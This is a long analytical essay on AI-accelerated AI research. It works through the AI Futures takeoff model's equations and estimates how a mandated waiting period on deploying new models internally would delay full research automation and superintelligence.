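AI companies use chips to train their final models and also for research, where they run smaller experiments to learn how to train the next model. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that growth in research compute could still explain much of it.

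Suppose AI lets a company's researchers devise and code four times as many experiments. Without more chips, most of the new experiments would have to wait. The company therefore has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion, and if it does, part of the faster progress is due to the extra chips.

Tadepalli puts numbers on this with a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

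labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI multiplies labour by *K* and the company also multiplies research compute by *K*, progress becomes *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K* times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from AI and 45% from the added compute. Applying that split to the 80% that METR credited to AI attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. This lowers the AI speed-up from 1.7 to 2^0.44, or about 1.36.

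The result depends on Anthropic expanding its research compute by the full factor *K*. It may not do so, because chips are scarce and any used for experiments can't be used for training runs or serving customers. If Anthropic multiplied its research compute by only *K*^0.5, AI's share would be 57%. The share drops below half only if the exponent is roughly 0.75 or more.

Public figures don't show how much Anthropic increased its research compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Research compute could have risen a lot within that total, but the total also includes training and serving customers. Even rapid growth in research compute would not be enough to support Tadepalli's argument. If research compute had been growing just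 as fast before October 2025, that growth would be part of the historical pace and could not explain a change in it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how Anthropic allocates its computing power. A series of such snapshots going back to 2024 would do more to settle the dispute than another formula.

One could fairly reply to Tadepalli that if the company bought more chips because of AI, AI deserves some credit for what the chips achieve. In a history of the past year, it probably does. For a waiting period, it is better to leave the chips' work out of AI's contribution, because researchers lose the newest model during the wait but keep all the chips. An estimate that credits that work to AI will exaggerate what researchers lose under the rule.

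### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Evidence from Google DeepMind helps show whether Anthropic is typical. In October 2026, DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). AI was writing most of DeepMind's production code by then, but the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. That explanation is much closer to Tadepalli's than to METR's.

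Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts could both be true if AI's help grew quickly in the autumn, or if it improved the models in ways the index missed. But the October report was based on a measured trend, while the interview gave only the phrase "a major factor". A forecaster should probably give the report more weight for the period it covers and treat the interview as a reason not to assume the trend has continued.

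DeepMind's steady trend doesn't refute METR's finding either, because the companies may really differ. Anthropic could be using AI more effectively, or it could be catching up after a slow start, which was one of METR's worries.

### What each reading does to the baseline

The table gives the starting speed-up that follows from each reading.

| Reading | Total pace compared with the past | Share due to AI | Speed-up from AI |
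|---|---|---|---|
| METR, central estimate | 2 | 80% | 1.7 |
| METR, low end | 1.3 | 80% | 1.2 |
| METR, high end | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
| METR's index with other companies' models included | 1.4 | 80% | 1.3 |
| Tadepalli | 2 | 44% | 1.4 |
| DeepMind, October report | About 1 | Little or none | About 1 |

On METR's central estimate, most of Lifland and colleagues' methods put SAR in 2027. Tadepalli's reading has a limited effect on that result because it leaves the total pace unchanged. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste gives a date in the second half of 2027 without assuming that AI speeds up research any further. It does assume that the recent pace continues, which on Tadepalli's reading means buying chips at the same rate. That reading does weaken the case for dates as early as February, which depend on AI's contribution continuing to grow.

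If DeepMind's October report applies to the whole frontier, most of the acceleration disappears, and the slower baselines of about 2030 look reasonable again. If it applies only to DeepMind, the baseline hardly changes, because the date of the first SAR depends on the fastest company, not the average one.

The evidence on today's pace is more informative about SAR than about superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until superintelligence. The recent speed-up is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would already have held research back, though a shortage could still do so later. Davidson also notes that if AI contributed little to the speed-up, research effort must have become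 more productive for some other reason, which would also strengthen the feedback loop once AI supplies the effort.

The baseline also determines how much time a law has to have an effect. If SAR arrives in February 2027, Congress will have had about a month under its new leadership, and a waiting period could affect only the time between SAR and superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the same law could delay several years' worth of new models.

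## The takeoff model: how AI progress feeds back into AI research

Gould and Bostock used a takeoff model that began as the *AI Futures Model*, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025 and has revised several times since.

The model follows only the leading company and projects how good its AI will be at AI research on each date. Each milestone corresponds to a level of that skill. Superintelligence is one of the hardest milestones to place, because it requires translating skill at AI research into skill at everything else, and the modelers call their translation "very rough". They define superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional. In this model, delaying superintelligence therefore mostly means delaying a very high level of skill at AI research.

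The equations form a loop. Better AI writes more code and chooses better experiments, which lead to better training methods, and those produce better AI. A reader wrote out the equations compactly in the comments on a copy of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), and the developers replied with a few qualifications.

### Effective compute

The number of chips a company trains on doesn't settle how good its model will be, because a better training method gets more out of the same chips. The authors combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

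*E* = *C* × *S*

Here *C* is the computing power used for training, and *S* is software efficiency, which measures how much better the company's methods are than those of a fixed reference date. If today's methods need a tenth as much computing power as the old ones to produce an equally good model, *S* is 10. *E* is the computing power the company would have needed to build its current model with the old methods, and it is the takeoff model's main measure of capability.

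In the model, computing power follows a fixed projection, so the company doesn't get more chips if its AI designs a better chip or earns more money. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant with the same kind of projection, in which computing power grows by about 180% a year. The original model also splits the company's computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. One developer explained in the comments that it is hard to say what the best split would be. A company that wanted the highest possible *E* on 31 December would use all its chips for experiments in the first part of the year and then switch them all to training, which no real company does.

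The rest of the loop determines *S*. In most of the authors' simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress towards human-level AI.

### Coding labour

As *E* rises, AI can do a growing share of the company's coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it approaches 100%. The labour that goes into a given task *i* is

*g*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ

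where *h*ᵢ is the human labour on the task, *a*ᵢ is the computing power spent on AI coders for it, and *η*ᵢ is how much coding the AI gets done per unit of computing power. For a task that AI can't yet do, *η*ᵢ is zero. Once *E* reaches the level needed for the task, *η*ᵢ becomes positive and keeps rising with *E*, so AI goes on getting more efficient at work it has already taken over.

The company needs every task done, and extra labour on one makes up poorly for a shortage on another. Total coding labour *G* is therefore calculated by averaging *g*ᵢ^−2 over all tasks, where *g*ᵢ is the labour on each task, and raising the result to the power −1/2. Suppose every task starts with one unit of labour, so *G* is 1, and AI then multiplies the labour on half the tasks by a hundred. *G* rises only to 1.4, because the other half now limits the total. If the human coders whose work AI has taken over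 move to the remaining tasks and double the labour there, *G* reaches 2.8. This is one reason why AI can write a large share of the code while the pace of research changes only modestly.

The model also discounts coding labour for crowding, because many coders working at once duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. It uses *L* = *G*^0.5, so quadrupling the coding labour only doubles what it contributes.

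### Why chips and coders can't fully replace each other

Experiments require both coding labour and computing power. A company with many coders and few chips will write experiments faster than it can run them. Its coders can partly make up for the shortage of chips, for instance by reducing the computing power each experiment needs or by catching a bug before it wastes a week of chip time, but each extra coder replaces fewer chips than the last. A company with many chips and few coders can run experiments faster than its coders can write them.

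The equation for this is a standard one in economics, the constant elasticity of substitution function:

*X* = (*α* × *Q*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*X* is the rate at which the company completes experiments. *Q* is the computing power for experiments raised to the power 0.65, since doubling the chips also produces less than double the useful results. *α* is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1. *ρ* sets how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At *ρ* = 1 they would be interchangeable, and at very large negative values the company would need them in a fixed ratio, like cars and drivers. Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to split the credit for Anthropic's acceleration, corresponds to *ρ* = 0. The takeoff model's median value for *ρ* is −0.155.

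Because *ρ* is negative, there is a ceiling on how much coding labour alone can speed up experiments, whereas with *ρ* at or above zero, enough of it could in principle speed them up without limit. If *Q* and *L* both start at 1, infinite coding labour raises *X* only to *α*^(1/*ρ*). The authors are very unsure how high the ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times the present pace.

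As the company nears that ceiling, further improvements in AI coding make less and less difference, but its choice of experiments can still improve.

### Research taste

In the model, taste is the value that a researcher gets out of each experiment. The median human researcher at the company has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. The model uses a lognormal distribution for human taste, so each standard deviation (SD) multiplies taste by the same factor. The 99.9th percentile is 3.1 SD above the median, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

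AI climbs the same ladder. Each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of SDs to the AI's taste, which makes taste a power of effective compute:

*T* ∝ *E*^*m*

where *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of *E*. Far above the human range, the authors add an upper limit that the curve gradually approaches.

The company as a whole benefits later than this equation suggests. AI replaces the human researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average over whoever is left. Replacing the weakest researchers barely changes this average, but once AI has overtaken nearly everyone, the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's. SAR, the milestone at which AI fully automates research, is reached when AI using 1% of the company's computing power has taste as good as if every researcher were as skilled as the company's best.

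Research effort is taste multiplied by experiments, *R* = *T* × *X*, so a company that doubles the value of each experiment gains as much as one that runs twice as many.

### From research effort to software efficiency

The last equation turns research effort into better methods:

d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1−*β*) × *R*

The left side is the rate at which software efficiency rises, and *β* measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, *R*/*S*^*β*. Each advance raises *S*, which increases the effort needed for the next one. A company with constant research effort would keep making progress, but more slowly every year.

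The AI Futures Project's previous model, made for the *AI 2027* scenario, left out diminishing returns by mistake. In that model, if AI made research effort twice as productive, software efficiency grew twice as fast indefinitely. Adding diminishing returns, together with lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding, made the median forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later.

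Economists have used equations of this form since the 1990s to describe how research produces growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies one to AI but counts only computing power for experiments as an input, because chips may be the main bottleneck. In a model like that, a waiting period causes no delay, since the company keeps its chips and no other input counts. The AI Futures Model can produce a delay only because it also counts AI labour and AI taste as inputs.

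### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Suppose AI has replaced all the human researchers, and the company gets no more chips and no further help from better coding. Only taste can then improve. If progress still keeps accelerating, this is called a taste-only singularity.

When software efficiency doubles, *E* doubles too, because computing power is constant. Taste rises by a factor of 2^*m*, while the next advance becomes harder by a factor of 2^*β*. The growth rate of software efficiency therefore changes by a factor of 2^(*m*−*β*). If *m* is larger than *β*, each doubling comes faster than the one before, until the limits on taste start to slow progress. If *m* is smaller, each doubling comes more slowly.

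In the median case from December 2025, *m* was 0.248 and *β* was 0.315, so each doubling of software efficiency slows growth to 2^−0.067, or about 95%, of its former rate. The AI Futures Project describes the same result by saying that each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the last. The two figures agree because doubling taste takes about four doublings of software efficiency, and four slowdowns of nearly 5% add up to about 20%.

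So in the median case, taste alone could not sustain an explosion. But *m* and *β* are close together and uncertain, and *m* was larger in 38% of the simulations. The other 62% can also reach superintelligence, because new chips keep arriving and better coding still helps somewhat. Some of those runs get there quickly, and others only after years of additional computing power. With Eli Lifland's parameters, 26% of runs went from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year, and 43% in less than three years.

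### Where the numbers come from

The authors write that only some of the parameter values are based on empirical data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". They relied on judgement mainly for the level of *E* at which AI can do all the coding and the speed at which its taste improves.

The original model relied on time horizons for the coding level. METR measures a model's time horizon as the length of the longest coding tasks, in human working time, that it can complete at a set success rate, such as 80%. The developers worked out how time horizons had grown with effective compute, extended the trend to the horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, and found the corresponding *E*. They then fitted the S-shaped automation curve to reach 100% at that *E* and to match their estimate of how much AI helps coders today.

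METR supplied the data for the trend, but the time horizon required for an Automated Coder is a matter of opinion. Lifland's estimate was around 130 years of human work, and Daniel Kokotajlo's was three years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that he had cut his estimate to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median estimate at the time was that horizons double every four months, so that change alone brings the Automated Coder about six months closer. The shape of the trend matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that varying how much easier each successive doubling gets could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

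In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the coding level. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version, uplift minus 1, the part due to AI, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, the part due to AI must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

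All three inputs involve judgement. Kokotajlo chose a present uplift of 2 after considering two sources. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. Estimates in Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Adjusting for an unusually strong model, Mythos Preview, lengthened that to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

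The remaining anchor is AI companies' revenue. In the December post, the group roughly forecast that annual revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Companies count revenue carefully, but nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to a given capability.

The three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose the thresholds for all of them. Each author then weighted the anchors and adjusted the results for whatever the model leaves out. Although they had built the model together, their final medians in August were spread over more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

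The waiting period depends at least as much on research taste. The authors estimated how fast AI taste improves from how fast AI had passed through the human range on other measures. There was little direct evidence about research taste itself, and the survey they used to check the shape of the human distribution had 12 respondents. According to ronbodkin, AI taste in the November version of the model improves by 3 standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. That is almost the distance from a median researcher to a one-in-a-thousand researcher, and it multiplies taste by about 3.5.

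Whether 3 SD a year is enough for a taste-only singularity depends on how much effective compute grew in that year. If *E* grew a hundredfold, or 6.6 doublings, *m* is about 0.28, a little below the December value of *β*. If *E* grew only tenfold, the same gain in taste took half as many doublings, so *m* is 0.55, far above *β*. A forecaster who takes the 3 SD from one version of the model and the growth of *E* from another can mistakenly predict an explosion instead of a fading takeoff.

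Kokotajlo calls the takeoff model the best existing model of AI research automation, but he trusts its takeoff speeds less than its dates for the Automated Coder. In November, Lifland and colleagues filtered the model's runs to match METR's estimate. This doesn't remove his doubt, because the filter selects faster runs without showing which parameter was wrong.

### One pass round the loop

A rough calculation shows how the parts fit together, using the median values of *m*, *β* and *ρ* and setting every quantity to 1 on day 0. The weight *α* is 0.63, which caps the effect of unlimited coding labour at about 20, near the middle of the authors' range on a logarithmic scale. Two further assumptions, made only for illustration, are that AI already chooses the company's experiments and that each doubling of *E* increases total coding labour by half.

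1. Over 60 days, computing power grows by 18%, which is what ronbodkin's 180% a year amounts to. Suppose software efficiency grows by 69% in the same time. Effective compute then doubles, since 1.18 × 1.69 ≈ 2.
2. Coding labour *G* rises to 1.5. After the discount for crowding, *L* is 1.5^0.5 ≈ 1.22.
3. Computing power for experiments also grows by 18%, so *Q* is 1.18^0.65 ≈ 1.11.
4. Putting *L* and *Q* into the equation for experiments gives *X* ≈ 1.15.
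5. Taste rises to 2^0.248 ≈ 1.19.
6. Research effort is 1.15 × 1.19 ≈ 1.37.
7. Ideas are now harder to find by a factor of 1.69^0.315 ≈ 1.18. The growth rate of software efficiency is therefore 1.37 / 1.18 ≈ 1.16 times what it was on day 0.

Software efficiency now doubles every 68 days instead of every 79, and the next pass through the feedback loop starts from this faster pace. In this example, the gain in taste and the growing difficulty of finding ideas almost cancel out, so nearly all the acceleration comes from additional chips and coding. If *m* were 0.4 instead of 0.248, taste would rise to 1.32 and software efficiency would grow 1.29 times as fast as it did at the old pace.

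The computer does this in tiny steps instead of 60-day ones. It solves the equations as differential equations, updating every quantity together.

### Where the waiting period enters

A waiting period changes which AI does the research. Without one, coding labour and taste on day *t* depend on *E*(*t*), the best model the company has on that day. With a wait of *w* days, they depend on *E*(*t* − *w*), the best model it had *w* days earlier. The growth rate of software efficiency becomes

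*T*(*E*(*t* − *w*)) × *X*(*t*) / *S*(*t*)^*β*

where the coding labour inside *X*(*t*) also comes from the older model. This is the most direct way to express the rule in these equations, and it matches Gould and Bostock's explanation that research carries on with the best model already in use.

Nothing else is lagged. Chips that arrive during the wait go straight into experiments and training. Human researchers keep working and can use whatever the company has already learned, so *S*(*t*) has no lag. For example, a method discovered yesterday with the help of an old model can go into the next training run today.

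If the 60-day wait takes effect on day 60 of the worked example, the researchers have to go back to the model from day 0, which is one doubling of effective compute behind.

| On day 60, compared with day 0 | No wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Coding labour, after crowding | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Experiments | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| Taste | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Research effort | 1.37 | 1.07 |
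| Growth rate of software efficiency | 1.16 | 0.91 |

Software progress continues, but about 22% slower than it would without the rule. After day 60 the researchers' tools start improving again, but they stay 60 days behind. If effective compute were doubling every 30 days, the same wait would put the tools two doublings behind and slow progress more.

The slowdown in research partly offsets itself, because a company that has made fewer discoveries has more of the easy ones left. *S*^*β* is therefore lower than it would have been on the same date, and each unit of research effort achieves more. The larger *β* is, the more of the lost progress the company recovers.

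In August, Lifland and colleagues revised the takeoff model to reflect that a company has to train an AI model before it benefits from a new method. The feedback loop therefore contains a lag even without a waiting period, and adding this lag made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model. If training takes 90 days, a discovery made today improves the researchers' tools after 90 days without the waiting period and after 150 days with it. The same waiting period makes a bigger proportional difference to a company that trains its models in two weeks.

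Häggström's estimate depended on the number of model generations, which does not appear in any of these equations. In the AI Futures Model, capability follows a smooth curve, and the wait is a constant lag along it. The wait makes the researchers' tools 60 days older than they would have been, whether the company releases two models a year or twenty.

This assumption also works when new models arrive at intervals. If a company finishes one every 120 days and there is no wait, the age of the model its researchers use runs from 0 to 120 days and averages 60. With a 60-day wait, the age runs from 60 to 180 days and averages 120. The wait adds 60 days to the average age, just as it does on the smooth curve. If the law let small improvements through without a wait, a forecaster would have to replace *w* with a smaller or changing number.

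The company in the model also can't react to the rule, because its shares of computing power are fixed. A real company might run fewer copies of its older AI coders during the wait and use the chips for experiments instead, or train smaller AI models more often. To include such a response, a forecaster has to change the shares by hand in the run with the wait, but not in the baseline.

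## Calculating the delay, by hand and in the published runs

A computer can calculate the delay by running a takeoff model with and without a waiting period and subtracting the dates when superintelligence arrives. The difference alone doesn't show what causes the delay. A small example worked by hand does, and it also gives a way to check the published figures.

### A hand example with four stages

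Suppose, for illustration, that a company is four stages of research away from a milestone. Each stage takes 12 work-months, where a work-month is the progress the company would make in one month without AI help. At the end of each stage, the company finishes a new AI model that doubles its research speed. The four stages run at speeds of 1, 2, 4 and 8, so they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 22.5 months in total.

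Now suppose each new model has to wait two months, and the researchers keep using the previous one in the meantime. The first stage still takes 12 months. The others change as follows:

1. In the second stage, research runs at speed 1 for two months and completes 2 work-months. The other 10 take 5 months at speed 2. The stage takes 7 months instead of 6.
2. In the third stage, two months at speed 2 complete 4 work-months, and the other 8 take 2 months at speed 4. The stage takes 4 months instead of 3.
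3. In the fourth stage, two months at speed 4 complete 8 work-months, and the other 4 take half a month at speed 8. The stage takes 2.5 months instead of 1.5.

The company reaches the milestone after 25.5 months, a delay of 3 months. There were three waits of two months each, but each wait cost only one month because the old model was half as fast as the new one. As long as the wait ends before the stage does, its cost is

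wait × (1 − old speed / new speed)

If a new model makes research only 10% faster, a two-month wait delays research by about five and a half days. If it makes research ten times faster, the same wait causes a delay of 1.8 months. The delay can't exceed the wait itself, and would equal it if research stopped completely. In this example, stopping research during each wait would cause a 6-month delay, twice the actual one.

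The wait adds one month to each of the last three stages. Each stage is shorter than the one before, so the wait makes the second stage 17% longer and the fourth 67% longer, slowing research most when it is fastest.

Tripling the wait to six months doesn't triple the delay.

| Stage | Speed with the newest model | Months with no wait | Months with a 2-month wait | Months with a 6-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
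| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Total | | 22.5 | 25.5 | 30 |

With a six-month wait, the delay is 7.5 months, not 9, because of the last stage. Research in that stage runs at speed 4 and takes 3 months, so the company reaches the milestone while its fastest model still has three months left to wait. Those three months add no delay because there is no research left to slow down. With a 12-month wait, the delay would be 13.5 months. Each month of waiting therefore causes an average of 1.5 months of delay when the wait is two months long, 1.25 when it is six and about 1.1 when it is twelve.

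### The logarithmic rule

A more general calculation treats the improvement as continuous, because real companies don't improve their models in a few equal jumps and a forecaster rarely knows how many jumps there will be.

Let *s* be the progress the company has made so far, in work-months, and let *v*(*s*) be the speed-up that its AI provides at that point. Without a waiting period, progress follows

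d*s*/d*t* = *v*(*s*)

With a wait of *w*, the speed-up comes from the model the company had *w* earlier:

d*s*/d*t* = *v*(*s*(*t* − *w*))

This version of the rule, as elifland and romeo describe it, lets a company use only AIs no more capable than those it had already trained a set time earlier.

The delay follows in three steps.

1. During one wait, the company makes about *w* × *v* work-months of progress, so the model in use is that far behind the newest one.
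2. If *v*′ is the amount by which the speed-up rises with each work-month, the older model's speed-up is lower by *w* × *v* × *v*′. Research runs at *v* × (1 − *w* × *v*′) instead of *v*.
3. A small amount of progress d*s* used to take d*s*/*v*. At the lower speed it takes about d*s*/*v* + *w* × (*v*′/*v*) × d*s*, as long as *w* × *v*′ is small. The second term is the delay.

Since *v*′/*v* is the slope of the logarithm of *v*, adding up the delays from start to finish gives

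delay ≈ *w* × ln(final speed-up / initial speed-up)

If the speed-up rises from 2 to 16 during the period in which the wait applies, the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is 2.08, so a 60-day wait causes a delay of about 125 days. Each doubling of the speed-up adds about 0.69 times the wait to the delay, which is 42 days for a 60-day wait and 10 days for a 14-day wait.

The formula doesn't include the length of the takeoff. If the speed-up rises from 2 to 16, the delay is about the same whether that takes one year or five, provided the speed-up changes little within a single wait. Two forecasters who disagree by years about the date of superintelligence can therefore agree about the delay. The delay is also not very sensitive to the final speed-up, which nobody knows well. If the speed-up rises to 32 instead of 16, the delay from a 60-day wait grows by a third, from 125 days to 166.

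Using the speed-up of overall progress, rather than that of research labour, matters more. Suppose AI's effect on research labour grows 25-fold. Putting 25 into the formula gives a delay of 193 days for a 60-day wait. But in Greenblatt's equation, progress rises only with labour to the power 0.55, and 25^0.55 is about 5.9, which gives a delay of 106 days.

The calculation needs no separate correction for new ideas getting harder to find, because it measures progress in work-months, and a harder advance takes more of them.

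For the hand example, the formula gives 2 × ln 8, or about 4.2 months, but the exact delay was 3 months. The two differ because the company in the example improves its AI in three large jumps. If a model doubles the speed of research in a single jump, the resulting delay is half the length of the wait, compared with 69% if the same doubling comes from many small improvements, each with its own wait. A smooth curve therefore somewhat overstates the delay for a company that rarely trains a new model.

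### Why the rule overstates the effect of long waits

The derivation assumes that the company keeps making progress at nearly its old pace during the wait. But the wait slows research, so the newest model doesn't get as far ahead of the one in use as the formula implies. The error is negligible for a short wait, but grows when the speed-up would have changed a lot within one wait.

One case has an exact solution. Suppose the speed-up grows exponentially at a rate *k* when there is no wait. With a wait, it eventually settles into slower exponential growth at a rate *q*. The model in use is then behind the newest by a factor of e^(*qw*), which reduces the growth rate by the same factor:

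*q* = *k* × e^(−*qw*)

Suppose the speed-up would double every 30 days without a waiting period. With a 60-day wait, it doubles every 60 days. This is consistent because the model in use is then exactly one doubling behind, so research runs at half speed and a doubling takes 60 days instead of 30. Going from a speed-up of 2 to one of 16 takes three doublings, or 180 days instead of 90. The company also loses about 10 days at the start, when its researchers must go back to a 60-day-old model that is two doublings behind. The total delay is about 100 days, less than the 125 that the logarithmic rule gives.

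The table shows the delay in reaching a speed-up of 16 when the waiting period starts at a speed-up of 2.

| | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic rule | 29 days | 125 days |
| Exact, if the speed-up doubles every 180 days | 28 days | 115 days |
| Exact, if the speed-up doubles every 30 days | 26 days | 100 days |

A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait. It causes 4.0 times as much delay in the slower takeoff and 3.8 times as much in the faster one. The 60-day wait adds a similar number of days to both takeoffs, but the proportional effect is much larger in the faster one, which more than doubles from 90 days to 190. The slower one grows from 540 days to 655.

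New chips are another reason the logarithmic rule tends to overestimate the delay. In the AI Futures Model, they arrive on a fixed schedule, regardless of how the research is going. If a company has fallen 30 days behind and extra chips then double the pace of its research, it can do the missing work in 15 days. A faster pace that comes from better AI doesn't shorten the delay in this way, because the company also gets the better AI later.

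### What Gould and Bostock found

In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, or 2.6 days for each day of waiting. A 60-day wait delays it by 126 days, an average of 2.1 per day of waiting. The extra 46 days of waiting therefore add 89 days of delay, or about 1.9 each. The exact solutions above also lead us to expect the delay per day of waiting to fall as the wait gets longer, but by less than this. The decline is probably larger here because the speed-up in a takeoff model can grow faster and faster, so a 60-day wait near the end covers a much larger improvement than one near the beginning.

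The logarithmic rule can also be used to infer the speed-up from the delay. A delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait implies that the speed-up grows by a factor of e^2.64, or about 14, between the start of the wait and superintelligence. The 60-day result implies a factor of only 8. The 14-day result is the better guide because the rule is more accurate for short waits, and even a factor of 14 is probably too low. Lifland and colleagues put the present speed-up from AI at 1.7. If the wait began at that level, progress would be at least 24 times faster than without AI by the time of superintelligence. The delay would be shorter if the final speed-up is lower than this, and somewhat longer if it reaches 100.

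Gould and Bostock attribute the modest delay to the deployed model being "only slightly behind" the new one. That would be true for most of a long takeoff, but in the last few months the deployed model would be quite far behind. In the previous section's rough calculation for the takeoff model, a 60-day wait slowed software progress by 22%. If the speed-up later doubled every 30 days, the same wait would halve the speed of research.

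Once the waiting period reaches 60 days, each extra day of waiting adds less than two days of delay. A one-year delay, the least that Amodei hoped for, would therefore take a wait of more than six months, even if that rate stopped falling.

### The AI Futures Project's medians

Lifland published the AI Futures Project's own figures the day before Gould and Bostock's post. His figures are for two milestones that come before superintelligence (ASI), SAR (full automation of AI research) and TED-AI (automation of nearly all white-collar work). For each milestone, he gives a range of delays for waiting periods of 60 to 90 days. The table assigns the low end of each range to 60 days and the high end to 90, and adds Gould and Bostock's results for ASI.

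| Milestone | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | About 2 weeks | About 2 months | About 2 months |
| TED-AI | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 months | About 5 months |
| ASI | 37 days | 126 days | Not given |

Later milestones slip more because the speed-up keeps growing. By the logarithmic rule, if a two-week wait delays SAR by two weeks, the speed-up grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, between the start of the wait and SAR. It grows by about the same factor again before TED-AI, which adds another two weeks, and then slightly less than doubles before superintelligence, which adds 9 days. As long as AI is the only thing speeding up research, the delay to each milestone carries over in full to the next.

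The numbers for ASI and the other milestones are consistent with each other, but this agreement isn't independent confirmation because both analyses use the AI Futures Project's modelling. An error in its equations could affect every row.

A simple curve can at least show whether the figures for different waits are consistent with each other. Lifland assumes that the wait starts in January 2027. According to ronbodkin, the Project's median date for TED-AI is July 2027, about 180 days later. If the speed-up grows exponentially over that period, it has to grow about 8.4-fold, doubling every 59 days, for a 14-day wait to delay TED-AI by four weeks. Under the equation for *q*, the speed-up would then double every 92 days with a 60-day wait and every 106 days with a 90-day wait.

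Including the loss when the rule takes effect, this curve gives a TED-AI delay of 3.5 months for a 60-day wait and 5.2 months for a 90-day wait. Lifland's figures are 3.5 and 5 months. The inputs are too rounded to expect such a close match, but it means that a reader who accepts a speed-up that grows about eightfold by July 2027 should also accept the Project's delays for TED-AI.

The curve fits the other two milestones less well. For SAR, it gives 1.9 months for a 60-day wait, in line with Lifland's figure, but 2.8 months for a 90-day wait, compared with his figure of about 2. One possible reason is that his figures are medians over many runs of the takeoff model. In some runs, SAR may arrive so soon after January, or even before it, that a longer wait has little research left to slow. For superintelligence, a curve that matches the 37 days for a 14-day wait gives 141 days for a 60-day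 wait, compared with Gould and Bostock's 126. The true delay should fall below the curve if the speed-up grows faster than exponentially after TED-AI.

Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide distributions. The delay could therefore be much shorter or longer than the median of 3.5 months. Adding that median to the median TED-AI date of July 2027 suggests that a 60-day wait would push TED-AI to about the end of October. This is only a rough estimate, because the runs with the middle date aren't necessarily the ones with the middle delay. By this estimate, about six months of progress would take nine and a half, so research over that period would proceed at a little under two-thirds of its former pace.

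The figures also depend on Lifland's generous assumption that every incremental improvement has to wait. If the law let half of the growth in the speed-up take effect immediately, the logarithmic rule would apply only to the other half, and the delays would be roughly half as long.

Lifland and the pair of Gould and Bostock don't disagree about the calculation, but they describe similar numbers differently. Gould and Bostock write on LessWrong that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by "only" 126 days. Lifland calls even the 14-day wait "non-negligible" if Anthropic keeps it throughout the takeoff, though he would like a much longer one.

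### Why a six-week training delay buys two or three days

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run is three times as long as its 14-day wait, but in Lifland's modelling the postponement delays superintelligence by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

Part of the reason is that the postponement happens only once. In the example calculated by hand, a two-month wait on a single model would have caused a one-month delay, and the delay reached three months because the wait applied three times.

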